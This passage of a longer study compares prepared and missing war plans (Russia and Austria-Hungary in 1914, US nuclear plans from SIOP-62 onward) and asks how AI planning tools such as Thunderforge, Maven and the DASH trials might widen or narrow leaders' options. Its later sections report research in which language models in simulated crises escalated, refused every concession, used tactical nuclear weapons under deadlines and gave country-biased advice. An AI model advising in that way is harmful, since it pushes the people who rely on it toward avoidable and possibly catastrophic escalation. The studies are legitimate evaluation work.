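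Rauchensteiner partly blames the railway plans, which the staff had adjusted but not rewritten since 1908. If he is right, the staff had planned for the switch, but the railwaymen could not carry it out in practice. Stone suspects that some officers wanted to destroy Serbia so badly that they made the technical details fit that aim. His direct evidence is thin, mainly a log entry of 29 July in which Straub noted that he and two colleagues agreed about the Russian mobilization. But Conrad had been calling for war with Serbia for years and knew that the emperor wanted to defeat Serbia first, so he had little reason to question advice that let him attack Serbia first.

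Conrad also seems to have passed on technical advice selectively. On the morning of 30 July Straub's office recommended 1 August as the better day to begin mobilizing against Russia, but Conrad told the foreign minister, Berchtold, that 31 July would be better. Stone guesses that he wanted to leave Berchtold less time to negotiate. Conrad did not keep his own commanders informed either. Oskar Potiorek, who commanded in the Balkans, complained that he did not know whether the troops meant for Case B were to strike Serbia first and then turn against Russia.

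Nicholas did not understand Russia's mobilization plan and had to rely on officers who did. Conrad had shaped Austria-Hungary's plan himself, set its deadline, and knew in time that Russia was mobilizing. Unlike Nicholas, he had an alternative, but he chose not to use it until it was too late to help.

### SIOP-62

In the 1950s several American military commands planned their own nuclear strikes, often against the same targets. In 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had a joint staff in Omaha combine these plans into a Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing on it for President Kennedy.

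The planners had cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, which they grouped around 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. With enough warning, the United States would launch 3,267 nuclear weapons at them. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives estimates of 104 million dead in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

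The plan had fourteen options, but they differed only in how many forces had time to get ready. Option 1 would have launched the 1,685 weapons on constant alert, and Option 14 would have launched everything. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Kennedy's national security adviser, counted sixteen options and pointed out in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that none of them was an alternative strategy.

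The president could withhold strikes on the Soviet Union's European satellites or on a category of target such as cities. But the Joint Chiefs warned him that this carried "grave risks", because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Early strikes would open corridors through the Soviet defences for later bombers, so leaving out some targets could endanger the attacks on others. Bombers and missiles that were held back might not survive to be used later. The military also had no effective way to rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out.

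The Joint Chiefs kept the plan simple because they expected a Soviet attack to wreck communications, and a long list of options to cause confusion just when the survivors needed clear orders. They also doubted that Soviet leaders could tell a strike on military targets from a total attack. Many of the roughly 800 military aiming points were close to cities, and fallout would kill millions in any case.

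### The objections of Kennedy's advisers

Criticism had begun under Eisenhower, who reportedly said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004) also records objections from his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and from army and navy leaders who feared that fallout would harm Americans and their allies. The commandant of the Marine Corps complained that the plan treated all communist countries alike, including any that stayed out of the war. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, called the expected fallout "fantastic".

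Kaysen wrote his memorandum in September 1961, while the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to Berlin. American plans for Berlin began with small ground operations. Kaysen asked whether killing 54 percent of the Soviet population was the right next step if the Soviets defeated a force of three divisions. He doubted that the president would be ready to take that step.

Kaysen also found that recalling bombers after a false alarm would temporarily weaken the American force. The United States could recall them until they passed a control line about six hours from their bases, but after returning they would need some eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. This would affect up to a third of the force's aircraft and missiles, with nearly half its weapons, and another 22 percent of the force might also have launched by then. Kaysen feared that leaders would resist admitting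 that an alarm was false because a recall would leave them weaker in the middle of a crisis.

As an alternative, Kaysen outlined a surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. It had 88 aiming points, and the first wave would hit 62: 46 bomber bases and 16 points at missile sites. If 21 bombers each hit two targets and 20 each hit one, 41 would be enough. The United States would send 55, to allow for a quarter dropping out on the way. He thought the first raid might kill between 500,000 and a million people.

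The raid existed only on paper. Kaysen admitted that its assumptions needed detailed study and exercises, and that some Soviet weapons could survive however well it went. If a few of them hit American cities, they could kill 5 to 13 million people. He defended the idea by writing that the choice might be between this raid and SIOP-62, the plan the president already had. A prepared plan that was terrible enough could thus make even a very risky surprise attack look moderate.

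### More options, but few small ones

The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect on 1 August 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara had asked for a way to spare cities at the start of a war, and the planners gave him five attack options. With combinations and exclusions, these allowed up to 4,000 courses of action, according to Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, gives figures for 1971, when the same five basic options were still in use.

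| Option in 1971 | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive strike on nuclear forces outside cities | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive strike on nuclear and other military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive strike on all targets, including cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory strike on nuclear and other military forces outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory strike on all targets, including cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

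The smallest option in 1971 used about as many weapons as the whole of SIOP-62. Two years later the smallest used 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Regional commanders had contingency plans for using a few weapons, but no national policy defined what such strikes should achieve.

Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, received their first SIOP briefing in January 1969, a week after taking office. Kissinger called the plan a "horror strategy" and asked for smaller options. The Joint Chiefs replied that the plan was fine and that changes would weaken it. When Kissinger visited the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and most of the missiles, his hosts deliberately withheld some details from him. A Pentagon study concluded that American command centres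 could carry out a prepared attack but probably could not survive long enough to direct a limited nuclear war.

By 1972 Kissinger was warning of "a risk of our being paralyzed in a crisis" because the United States had no option smaller than the SIOP. A Pentagon panel proposed dividing the options into major, selective and limited attacks. General John Meyer of Strategic Air Command said in April 1973 that his officers would need a presidential directive before they could design limited options. In August the director of the Joint Staff estimated that the work would take up to two years.

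Nixon signed the directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), on 17 January 1974. It ordered the military to prepare a wide range of limited options that could show an enemy both resolve and restraint. Until then, the Joint Chiefs had developed all the options, although Eisenhower had approved the mix of targets behind SIOP-62. A memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that no president before NSDM-242 had given guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict.

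The directive itself created no prepared options. The Pentagon's guidance of April 1974 set detailed requirements for major and selective attacks but described limited ones only in general terms. Burr thinks this may be because plausible limited attacks were hard to design. A new plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976. A memorandum to President Carter, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, still reported that the government had not effectively carried out several actions that NSDM-242 called for. According to Burr, limited options became available in the late 1970s and early 1980s, five years or more after Nixon's order. Much of the SIOP remains secret, so it is hard to judge how usable these options were even then.

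### Did limited options make nuclear war more likely?

In December 1973 members of the State Department's planning staff warned Kissinger in a paper that the new options might weaken deterrence and encourage the government to rely too much on nuclear weapons. They also feared "overconfidence in the applicability of nuclear escalation". They argued that a president would almost never act if he could only destroy whole countries, but might be tempted to try a small strike if one were available. Kissinger wrote on the paper that it was good but that he disagreed with much of it.

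A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that without limited options a president would use nuclear weapons in one severe crisis out of a hundred, and that every such use would become an all-out war. With limited options, he would use them in four crises out of a hundred. All-out war then becomes less likely only if fewer than one in four limited strikes escalates. More generally, if u is the chance of nuclear use without limited options, v the chance with them, and e the share of limited strikes that escalate, limited options reduce the risk of all-out war only when

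ve < u

Nobody had good evidence of how likely limited nuclear strikes were to escalate to all-out war. General Richard Yudkin of the Air Force argued in 1969 that both sides would resist escalating to all-out attacks, and Kissinger expected Soviet leaders to look for excuses not to escalate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, thought the Soviets could escalate through misunderstanding. The CIA judged in a 1974 study that the Soviets were less likely to adopt limited intercontinental strikes than limited strikes within a region such as Europe.

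The size of a strike also mattered. Meyer doubted that the Soviets would regard anything more than "a few missiles" as limited, especially in a crisis. Yet in an American war game about a Soviet invasion of Iran, the players used 54 nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) reports that a memorandum of January 1974 expressed optimism that such use could signal resolve and prevent a wider war. Later that year Kissinger complained that many of the proposed options were too timid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option* quotes a memorandum in which he argued that a mild strike might only persuade the enemy to continue. Perhaps no strike could be both small enough for the Soviets to recognize it as limited and large enough to make them stop.

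Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, faced a similar difficulty with partial mobilization, which had to frighten Austria-Hungary without alarming Germany. Unlike a limited nuclear strike, partial mobilization could fail without killing anyone, so the case for preparing a limited option was stronger in Russia than in the United States.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who defined the options | Was an alternative prepared? | Cost of switching | Did the leaders know in advance? |
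|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1914 | General staff | No | Low on 30 July, probably high some days later | No, they learned during the crisis |
| Germany, 1914 | General staff | Not after 1913 | Prohibitive for Moltke, manageable for Staabs | Wilhelm apparently did not |
| Austria-Hungary, 1914 | General staff under Conrad | Yes, though its railway plans were old | Probably low until early August | Yes |
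| United States, 1961 | Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command | No, apart from withholding some strikes | Several hours of weakness after a recall | Kennedy received a briefing five months after the plan took effect |
| United States after 1974 | The military, under a presidential directive | Slowly and in part | Risk of escalation, and command centres that might not survive | Yes, in outline |

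Austria-Hungary is the strongest evidence that preparing a second plan is not enough. It did better than Russia on nearly every point in the table, yet its army did badly on both fronts. Preparation gave Conrad several days to choose, but he chose badly. This does not show that Russia's missing plan was unimportant, because Nicholas wanted the milder course and had no workable plan for it, whereas Conrad had a workable plan and preferred another.

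In all three empires, the officers who estimated how disruptive switching plans would be belonged to the staff that had written the plan, and nobody outside that staff could check their figures during the crisis. Other soldiers seriously challenged Moltke's claim about the German railways and Straub's about the Austrian ones, but only years after the war. Someone could have asked the same questions in peacetime. Francis Joseph had Conrad's report with its two deadlines four months before the war, but neither he nor his heir, Franz Ferdinand, had ever examined the war plans closely.

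American civilians did examine their country's war plan before any war began. Kaysen and later Kissinger's staff studied the SIOP and forced the military to explain why it offered so little choice. Their progress was slow, partly because they depended on Strategic Air Command for the details and partly because presidents lost interest. Nixon was preoccupied with Watergate soon after he signed NSDM-242. The memorandum to Carter argued that nuclear plans would reflect a president's preferences only if he dealt repeatedly with the planners, and it encouraged him to accept an invitation to Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha.

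## Which parts of a missing plan an AI planning system could supply

Moltke said in 1914 that Germany's deployment plan had taken a year to complete, and in 1973 the director of the American Joint Staff expected smaller nuclear options to take up to two years. AI planning systems, which draft, compare or revise military plans for a staff, could shorten this kind of work. They now often use language models. By late 2026 the United States and NATO were using several, though mainly to find and strike targets.

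### What military staffs were using in late 2026

Thunderforge is the American project closest to the work of the Russian general staff. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, gave Scale AI a prototype contract to build planning tools for the Pacific and European commands. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the tools would combine Scale AI's agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft. That June the Pacific command was about to try them in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

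Both commands were using Thunderforge by October 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a press summary of a Breaking Defense article. Agents could build a simulation scenario in hours, a job that had taken specialist programmers weeks. In a test by an unnamed defence research organization, planning teams finished mission analysis, an early stage in which a staff works out what its task requires, 36% faster than control groups. Their work was as good or better. The article also promoted a Scale AI e-book. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the e-book, applies the 36% figure to "strategic and operational planning time", but the test seems to support it only for mission analysis.

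Many more people use Palantir's Maven Smart System. It puts satellite images, drone video and the positions of friendly forces on one map and suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike a target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists deliberate planning among Maven's basic functions but takes most of its examples from targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched one that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

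The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that month that Maven now also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). But he also told a conference audience that the department was not yet good at connecting its supply chains and logistics (Harper, 2026).

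NATO's version reached initial operating capability in 2026. By the end of November everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the rollout, said the generals supported it but many officers of his rank preferred to keep using PowerPoint.

US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, does work more like a mobilization section's. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, it put data specialists beside its operations staff for the first time. They built about 33 apps in two weeks and tried to deliver a first version of each within a day, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. One tool searched State Department cables for anything that affected transport, such as limits on bases and overflights.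 The team then extended it to summarize the previous day's movements, including how many were late. The tool produced this summary in about fifteen seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours.

### Trials of machine-drafted plans

The US Air Force has published more detailed results from DASH, a series of two-week trials in which companies built planning tools and the organizers compared them with officers working unaided. DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, tested how well they matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the officers produced three in sixteen minutes. Some of the ten would not have worked. He gave the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

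The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, with accuracy on a par with the officers'. One tool gave valid recommendations 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. An officer checking just one company's solutions at one minute each would need five hours per problem, so checking can easily become the slowest part of the work.

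DASH 3, held later in 2025, was closer to mobilization planning because it dealt with sequences of actions, such as moving aircraft to new bases. American, Canadian and British officers took part. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force that the AI tools took less than a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, while officers took about nineteen minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. The organizers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

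The 97% figure needs some qualification. Richards and Arrington (2026) point out in *The Machine Staff* that the company behind the best tool had cleaned and standardized the data before the software received the problem. The Air Force also compared its best tool with the typical officer. The simulation did not include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. One participant described some of the plans as about 80% solutions, good enough to start from but not to carry out.

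Researchers have made progress by checking draft plans in a simulator. In *IFPV* (2026), several language-model agents divide up the planning and a simulated opponent tests the result. This system improved mission success by 19.4% over a language model that wrote its plan in one step, and cut the average cost of an operation by 41.7%. Language models have improved a good deal since the DASH trials of 2025, so current tools probably make fewer mistakes.

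### An Austria-only mobilization, part by part

Suppose that on 24 July 1914 Yanushkevich had the planning software of 2026 and his staff had already entered its mobilization records, but the railways, telegraph and printing presses were still those of 1914. Nobody has tested such software on the Russian schedule, so any answer about 1914 relies on analogy with modern trials.

| Component | What software could produce in days | What people would still have to provide |
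|---|---|---|
| List of units | The full list, with replacements for corps in the Warsaw district | A decision about which frontier to leave weak |
| Reservists | A new assignment for each man | Accurate records from local offices |
| Train timetable | A draft for every line | Working engines, ramps and stations |
| Check on a later general mobilization | The delay for each possible day of switching | Trains and men held in reserve |
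| Call-up orders | The text and the distribution list | Signatures, printing and delivery |
| Stocks at the railheads | The quantities needed | Food, fodder and ammunition |
| Railway and district staffs | Instructions and exercises | Practice |
| Allied consent | A draft note to Paris | France's agreement |

The components in the first four rows mostly require computation. The list of units would be the quickest to produce. Software could find new destinations for the two Moscow corps that were due to assemble in the Warsaw district, and show where the line in Galicia would be thin without the three corps based in that district.

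The staff needed to separate the interior districts' reservists by destination, a large matching problem of the kind computers handle well. Collecting the data would be harder. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how AI could help today's American forces resupply ammunition and plan daily air missions. It found the main obstacle was access to data, much of it in slides and spreadsheets that individual units kept for themselves. Russian planners had similar trouble with the border guards' plan, and faster drafting would not have made other offices answer their questions sooner.

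The timetable shows both the value of software and its limits. At 130 trains per corps and 32 trains a day on a good double-track line, sending the two Moscow corps to the Kiev district along one line would take

2 × 130 ÷ 32 ≈ 8 days

and would hold up everything behind them. A program could compare thousands of ways of spreading the 260 trains over several lines. It could not know that a loading ramp was broken unless a railwayman had reported it.

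The program might have been most useful for checking how much a partial mobilization would delay a later general one. It could simulate a partial mobilization starting on day 1 and a general one ordered on day 2, 3, 4 and so on, and calculate how late the armies facing Germany would be in each case. Sazonov could have used these delays to weigh the military risk, though he would still have had to judge how likely Germany was to fight.

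The remaining components need more than calculation. Software could write new call-up orders in minutes, but an officer would still have had to carry them round the city for signature. Any reservist assigned to a new unit would also have needed a new notice, which someone would have had to print and carry to his village. A modern state could send such notices to reservists' phones.

Stocks would take longer, because a corps that left its trains at a new station would need bread, fodder and ammunition there. During the Iran war, Transportation Command could send aircraft through other ports and airfields partly because it had stored fuel in several places beforehand and added vehicles and people in the region. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) quotes its commander, General Randall Reed, as saying that the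 command never plans around "a single point of success". He said it had focused for a year and a half on connecting what different regions contribute. The software helped his staff see and choose among routes that this earlier work had made usable.

Russian troops had little practice with their existing timetable and would have been even less prepared for an unfamiliar one. Software can generate realistic training exercises, but thousands of railwaymen and soldiers cannot all do them in a week.

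France's consent to a partial mobilization was a political decision. A language model could have identified in seconds that Article 2 of the military convention, read literally, did not allow one, and it could have drafted a note proposing an exception. Transportation Command's cable tool did something comparable by picking out restrictions on overflights, but only diplomats could persuade another government to lift them. In July 1914 the French government would have had to accept a possible delay to the Russian attack on East Prussia, and its president was at sea for part of the week.

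How much these gaps mattered depends on what Sazonov wanted from partial mobilization. A campaign in Galicia needed all eight components, but a threat needed fewer, because regiments at full strength in their garrisons might have been enough to worry Vienna. The most important missing piece for a threat was an assurance that Russia could still mobilize against Germany in time. Software could have calculated how much partial mobilization would delay this, and the staff could perhaps have shortened the delay by holding back some trains and reservists.

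### The case for continuous replanning

Continuous replanning would have helped most in the twenty months before the crisis. A system that tested every proposed measure against the mobilization schedule would have shown within days that the partial mobilization Sukhomlinov proposed in November 1912 had no timetable. The government would then have had until July 1914 to fill depots, rehearse and talk to France. Most of these preparations were ordinary staff work that would have taken months rather than years.

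A routine check might have revealed the gap even earlier. Russia had two likely enemies in Europe, so it could face Germany alone, Austria-Hungary alone, or both. A planning system that had to report the state of preparation for all three cases would have shown that Russia had no plan for fighting either enemy alone. The staff had sound reasons to think these gaps unimportant, but a minister who saw them could have asked about them.

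Software would also weaken the best excuse for keeping a single plan, the labour of maintaining a second. If a county corrected its number of horses, a program could update both schedules at once. Scale AI promises "living plans" that adjust as the battlefield changes and would replace the "static binder". The Pentagon already has a related tool for targeting and battle management. Agent Network, launched in June 2026, constantly scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its value for mobilization is again an inference by analogy.

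The system could also have helped during the crisis week. If Sazonov had had access to the staff's figures on 24 July, he could have learned of the likely delay before the ministers approved his proposal, without relying on Yanushkevich to pass on Dobrorolsky's warning. Better software would have changed little, however, if the generals had kept it to themselves. At Transportation Command, the political adviser and the operations staff shared such tools.

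The Russian staff already knew part of the problem, and its reform was still unfinished when the crisis came. Pointing out the missing plan would therefore not have been enough. Someone with authority still had to decide that a mobilization against Austria alone was worth preparing.

### The case that it would have produced a paper option

Scale AI also writes that "agentic systems deliver every option". By the standards of 1914, these would be options on paper, and a leader in a hurry could easily mistake one for a prepared option. The two orders drawn up on 28 July already looked equally ready. Planning software would have added a timetable, lists of units and maps to the partial order. The generals could no longer have objected that there was no plan, but the depots would still have been empty and the railwaymen untrained.

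Small error rates add up in a plan with many connected parts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a program plans the movement of each of the thirteen corps for the Austrian front separately and gets each one right 97% of the time, the best figure from DASH 3. If the errors are independent, the chance that all thirteen are right is

0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

so one timetable in three would contain at least one corps with an unworkable plan. At 70% the chance of a fully correct timetable falls to about 1%. The trials measured a different task, and real errors would not be independent, so these are not forecasts for a mobilization. Unaided officers did much worse in DASH 3, but the officers who wrote the Russian schedule had years to correct it and had held test mobilizations.

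Someone has to find the errors in an AI system's plan, and Breaking Defense (2025) noted in its report on DASH 2 that subtle mistakes are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. A timetable might send a cavalry division to a station without enough water for its horses, and only an officer who knew the station would notice. Richards and Arrington favour using AI to make headquarters smaller and more expert, but warn that cutting too many people removes the redundancy that keeps a staff working in a crisis. In 1914 Russia already depended on a handful of officers who understood the whole schedule.

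Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, recommends training officers in simulated planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection, so that they do not accept a machine's answer out of habit. Sazonov and the Tsar would have needed such training at least as much as the generals, because they could not judge a timetable themselves.

A plan that looked convincing on paper might still have been useful. With a detailed plan for partial mobilization in front of him, Nicholas might have held out longer on 30 July, and Germany might have stayed out. But if Germany had attacked a week later, Russia would have discovered the plan's mistakes with its trains already moving, and the war could have gone worse for it.

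A backup for an AI system can also exist only on paper, as the Pentagon found in 2026. Maven's language tools had run on models from one company, Anthropic. After a contract dispute, the government ordered its agencies to stop using them within six months. Other companies had capable models, but CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, as saying that he could not simply switch them on, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. The comparison with a mobilization is loose, since replacing a supplier over several months is far less urgent than mobilizing an army. Still, if an army relied on one planning system to keep several war plans ready, losing that system could leave it unable to revise any of them.

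A staff could reduce the danger by recording beside every plan when each district last confirmed its lists, how many days of food were at each station, when troops last rehearsed the move, and whether the ally had agreed. Software could keep this record current and withhold the label "prepared" from any plan with a missing component. By that test, Russia's general mobilization would also have had gaps, because its troops had hardly practised boarding their trains.

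## Whether AI advice widens or narrows the options leaders consider

Planning software can draft hundreds of courses of action in an hour and still leave a leader with no more real choice than before. The options may all assume the same enemy, or repeat one idea with small changes. The staff may drop the moderate options when ranking them, and the leader may be unable to question a judgment that an option is infeasible. Most of the relevant experiments put language models into simulated crises or gave people machine advice on one narrow task.

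### Inheriting the staff's enemy

An automated planner builds its options from what the staff enters. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a program that can generate every possible option once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. Mission analysis comes first and needs the most precision, because mistakes there lead to flawed options. In 1914 the Russian staff would have entered both the German and the Austro-Hungarian armies as enemies. The program could then have generated many versions of variants A and G without producing a plan in which Germany stayed out.

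Language models also bring their own assumptions, and CSIS and Scale AI have built two benchmarks to look for them. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, swapping the countries involved. The models tended to recommend force more often to the United States and Britain than to China or Russia. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight newer models. Seven of the eight chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. Some of these differences may be sensible, since countries differ. But an officer who asks for one recommendation cannot see how much it depended on the country's name.

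Early wargame studies raised a related worry that models may tend to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play eight countries for fourteen simulated days, and all five models escalated. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that the models had learned from a scholarly literature that focuses more on how states escalate than on how they de-escalate.

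Newer models also avoided concessions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The games had winners and losers, which may have made every concession look like a defeat. Still, an adviser that avoided concessions would have been unlikely to suggest that Russia stop its preparations on the German frontier, a step probably needed for a partial mobilization to reassure Berlin.

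Deadlines also seemed to increase escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of each scenario. If the Russian generals had entered their partly imaginary deadline of July 1914 into such a system as fact, they might have received more forceful advice.

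One remedy is to instruct the system to consider what the staff has left out. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the 2024 wargame with a small open model. When the model was told to write private notes on de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. An instruction to balance aims against risks cut the score by 28%, and a short summary of research on escalation by only 8%. The study ran each version ten times on a single model, so the exact figures are not reliable, but adding a few dozen words to the instructions clearly changed the advice.

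Elbaum and Panter also cut the score by 48% by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. This made the results calmer and more alike, so a staff searching for a neglected option would want a higher temperature.

The instruction about de-escalation steered the model towards actions already on its list. A planning staff would have to go further and ask for plans for wars it did not expect. A simple rule would be to draft a plan for every combination of possible enemies. Russia had five (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire, Sweden and Japan), which makes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible wars. Software could draft all 31 plans, but the army could prepare for only a few. The foreign minister would need a say in which ones, because a staff left to choose would probably pick the war it already expected.

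### Many drafts of one idea

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the Swedish defence research agency to support a commander during combat. It generates thousands of alternative actions for a single mechanized battalion and looks for those with better expected outcomes. The battalion already has its mission, so the commander needs variety in the details of how to carry it out. A government needs different political options, and a thousand timetables for general mobilization would still have given Nicholas II only one.

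Language models may repeat themselves in a similar way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored the answers' similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, so the researchers warned that combining models might add little variety.

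*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a style, so they score highly even when their ideas differ. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief would typically score about 0.7. Some excess similarity remained after the paper allowed for this. Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests are, so it is unclear whether a human staff would do better.

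Their own data suggest a more useful picture, with one dominant idea and many rare ones. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% used a river. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the figure was 85.1%. Ten such answers drawn at random would all be rivers about one time in five, since

0.851¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

If an idea turns up in only 1% of an AI's answers, a user would need about 230 answers for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. If war plans follow a similar pattern, which nobody has shown, a staff could find an unusual concept by asking often enough, but an officer would still have to recognize it among hundreds of ordinary drafts.

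When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to avoid clichés or the obvious answer, the share of the most common idea fell only from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

Models also make somewhat similar choices in crises. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that student teams had used in four crisis exercises. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with each other was 0.41, and including the students' choices lowered it only to 0.39. The models disagreed often enough that a staff could learn something by consulting several.

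How much a second or third model would add depends on the question. In Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly on how far to escalate. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, so consulting more than one model would have added little there.

Disagreement between models can also be noise. When the researchers put each escalation question to the same model five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions. The language of the question can matter too. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A staff that consults several models should ask each one repeatedly and check whether the models differ from one another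 more than each model's own answers vary. It should also give them different starting assumptions, because six models that all received the Russian staff's list of enemies would still plan for a war with Germany.

### How a shortlist can lose the middle course

No leader can read 300 drafts, so an officer or a program has to rank them. The invented scores below, from 0 to 10, show how ranking can exclude a middle course.

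| Option | Readiness for war with Germany | Pressure on Austria-Hungary | Chance of keeping Germany out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mobilization | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Partial mobilization | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Diplomatic protest | 6 | 1 | 9 |

Partial mobilization scores lowest for readiness because it would disrupt a later general mobilization, whereas a protest would leave the schedule intact. It isn't the best option on any measure, so a program that listed only the best option on each would omit it, as would a program that listed the two best options for readiness. But if the government gives the three measures weights of 10%, 40% and 50%, partial mobilization scores 6.2 and the other two options score 5.5 each. The weights depend on political aims, so a staff that sets them is making a political decision, perhaps without noticing.

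Leaving out the middle option can also distort a model's advice. In Jensen and colleagues' foreign-policy benchmark, every model was less likely to recommend a major intervention when the list also included a limited one. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but switched to recommending a threat of force when that was an option. Part of this shift occurs because any new option takes some answers from the others. Even so, a staff that asked a model to choose between general mobilization and no mobilization could easily mistake its answer for a real preference.

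The best evidence on how people use shortlists comes from medicine. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues had 228 American critical care physicians treat simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs from a grid, and five experts had already rated every combination. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some two or three options to consider, and some options to avoid. The researchers picked difficult cases, in which the software was often wrong.

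| Advice | Share of decisions that were optimal |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommendation | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

Only the difference between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid was statistically significant. Physicians who saw a single poor recommendation often moved to a neighbouring treatment on the grid, which was usually better. Those who saw a shortlist chose a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice, whether the list was good or bad. They also seemed to choose neighbouring treatments less often, though that result fell just short of significance. Several said that conflicting suggestions confused them.

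A shortlist can therefore discourage even experts from considering options between those listed. Political leaders would probably find this harder to resist. Nicholas could not adjust a mobilization schedule on his own judgment the way a physician can adjust a dose. He would have had to know that a middle course existed and ask the staff to work it out.

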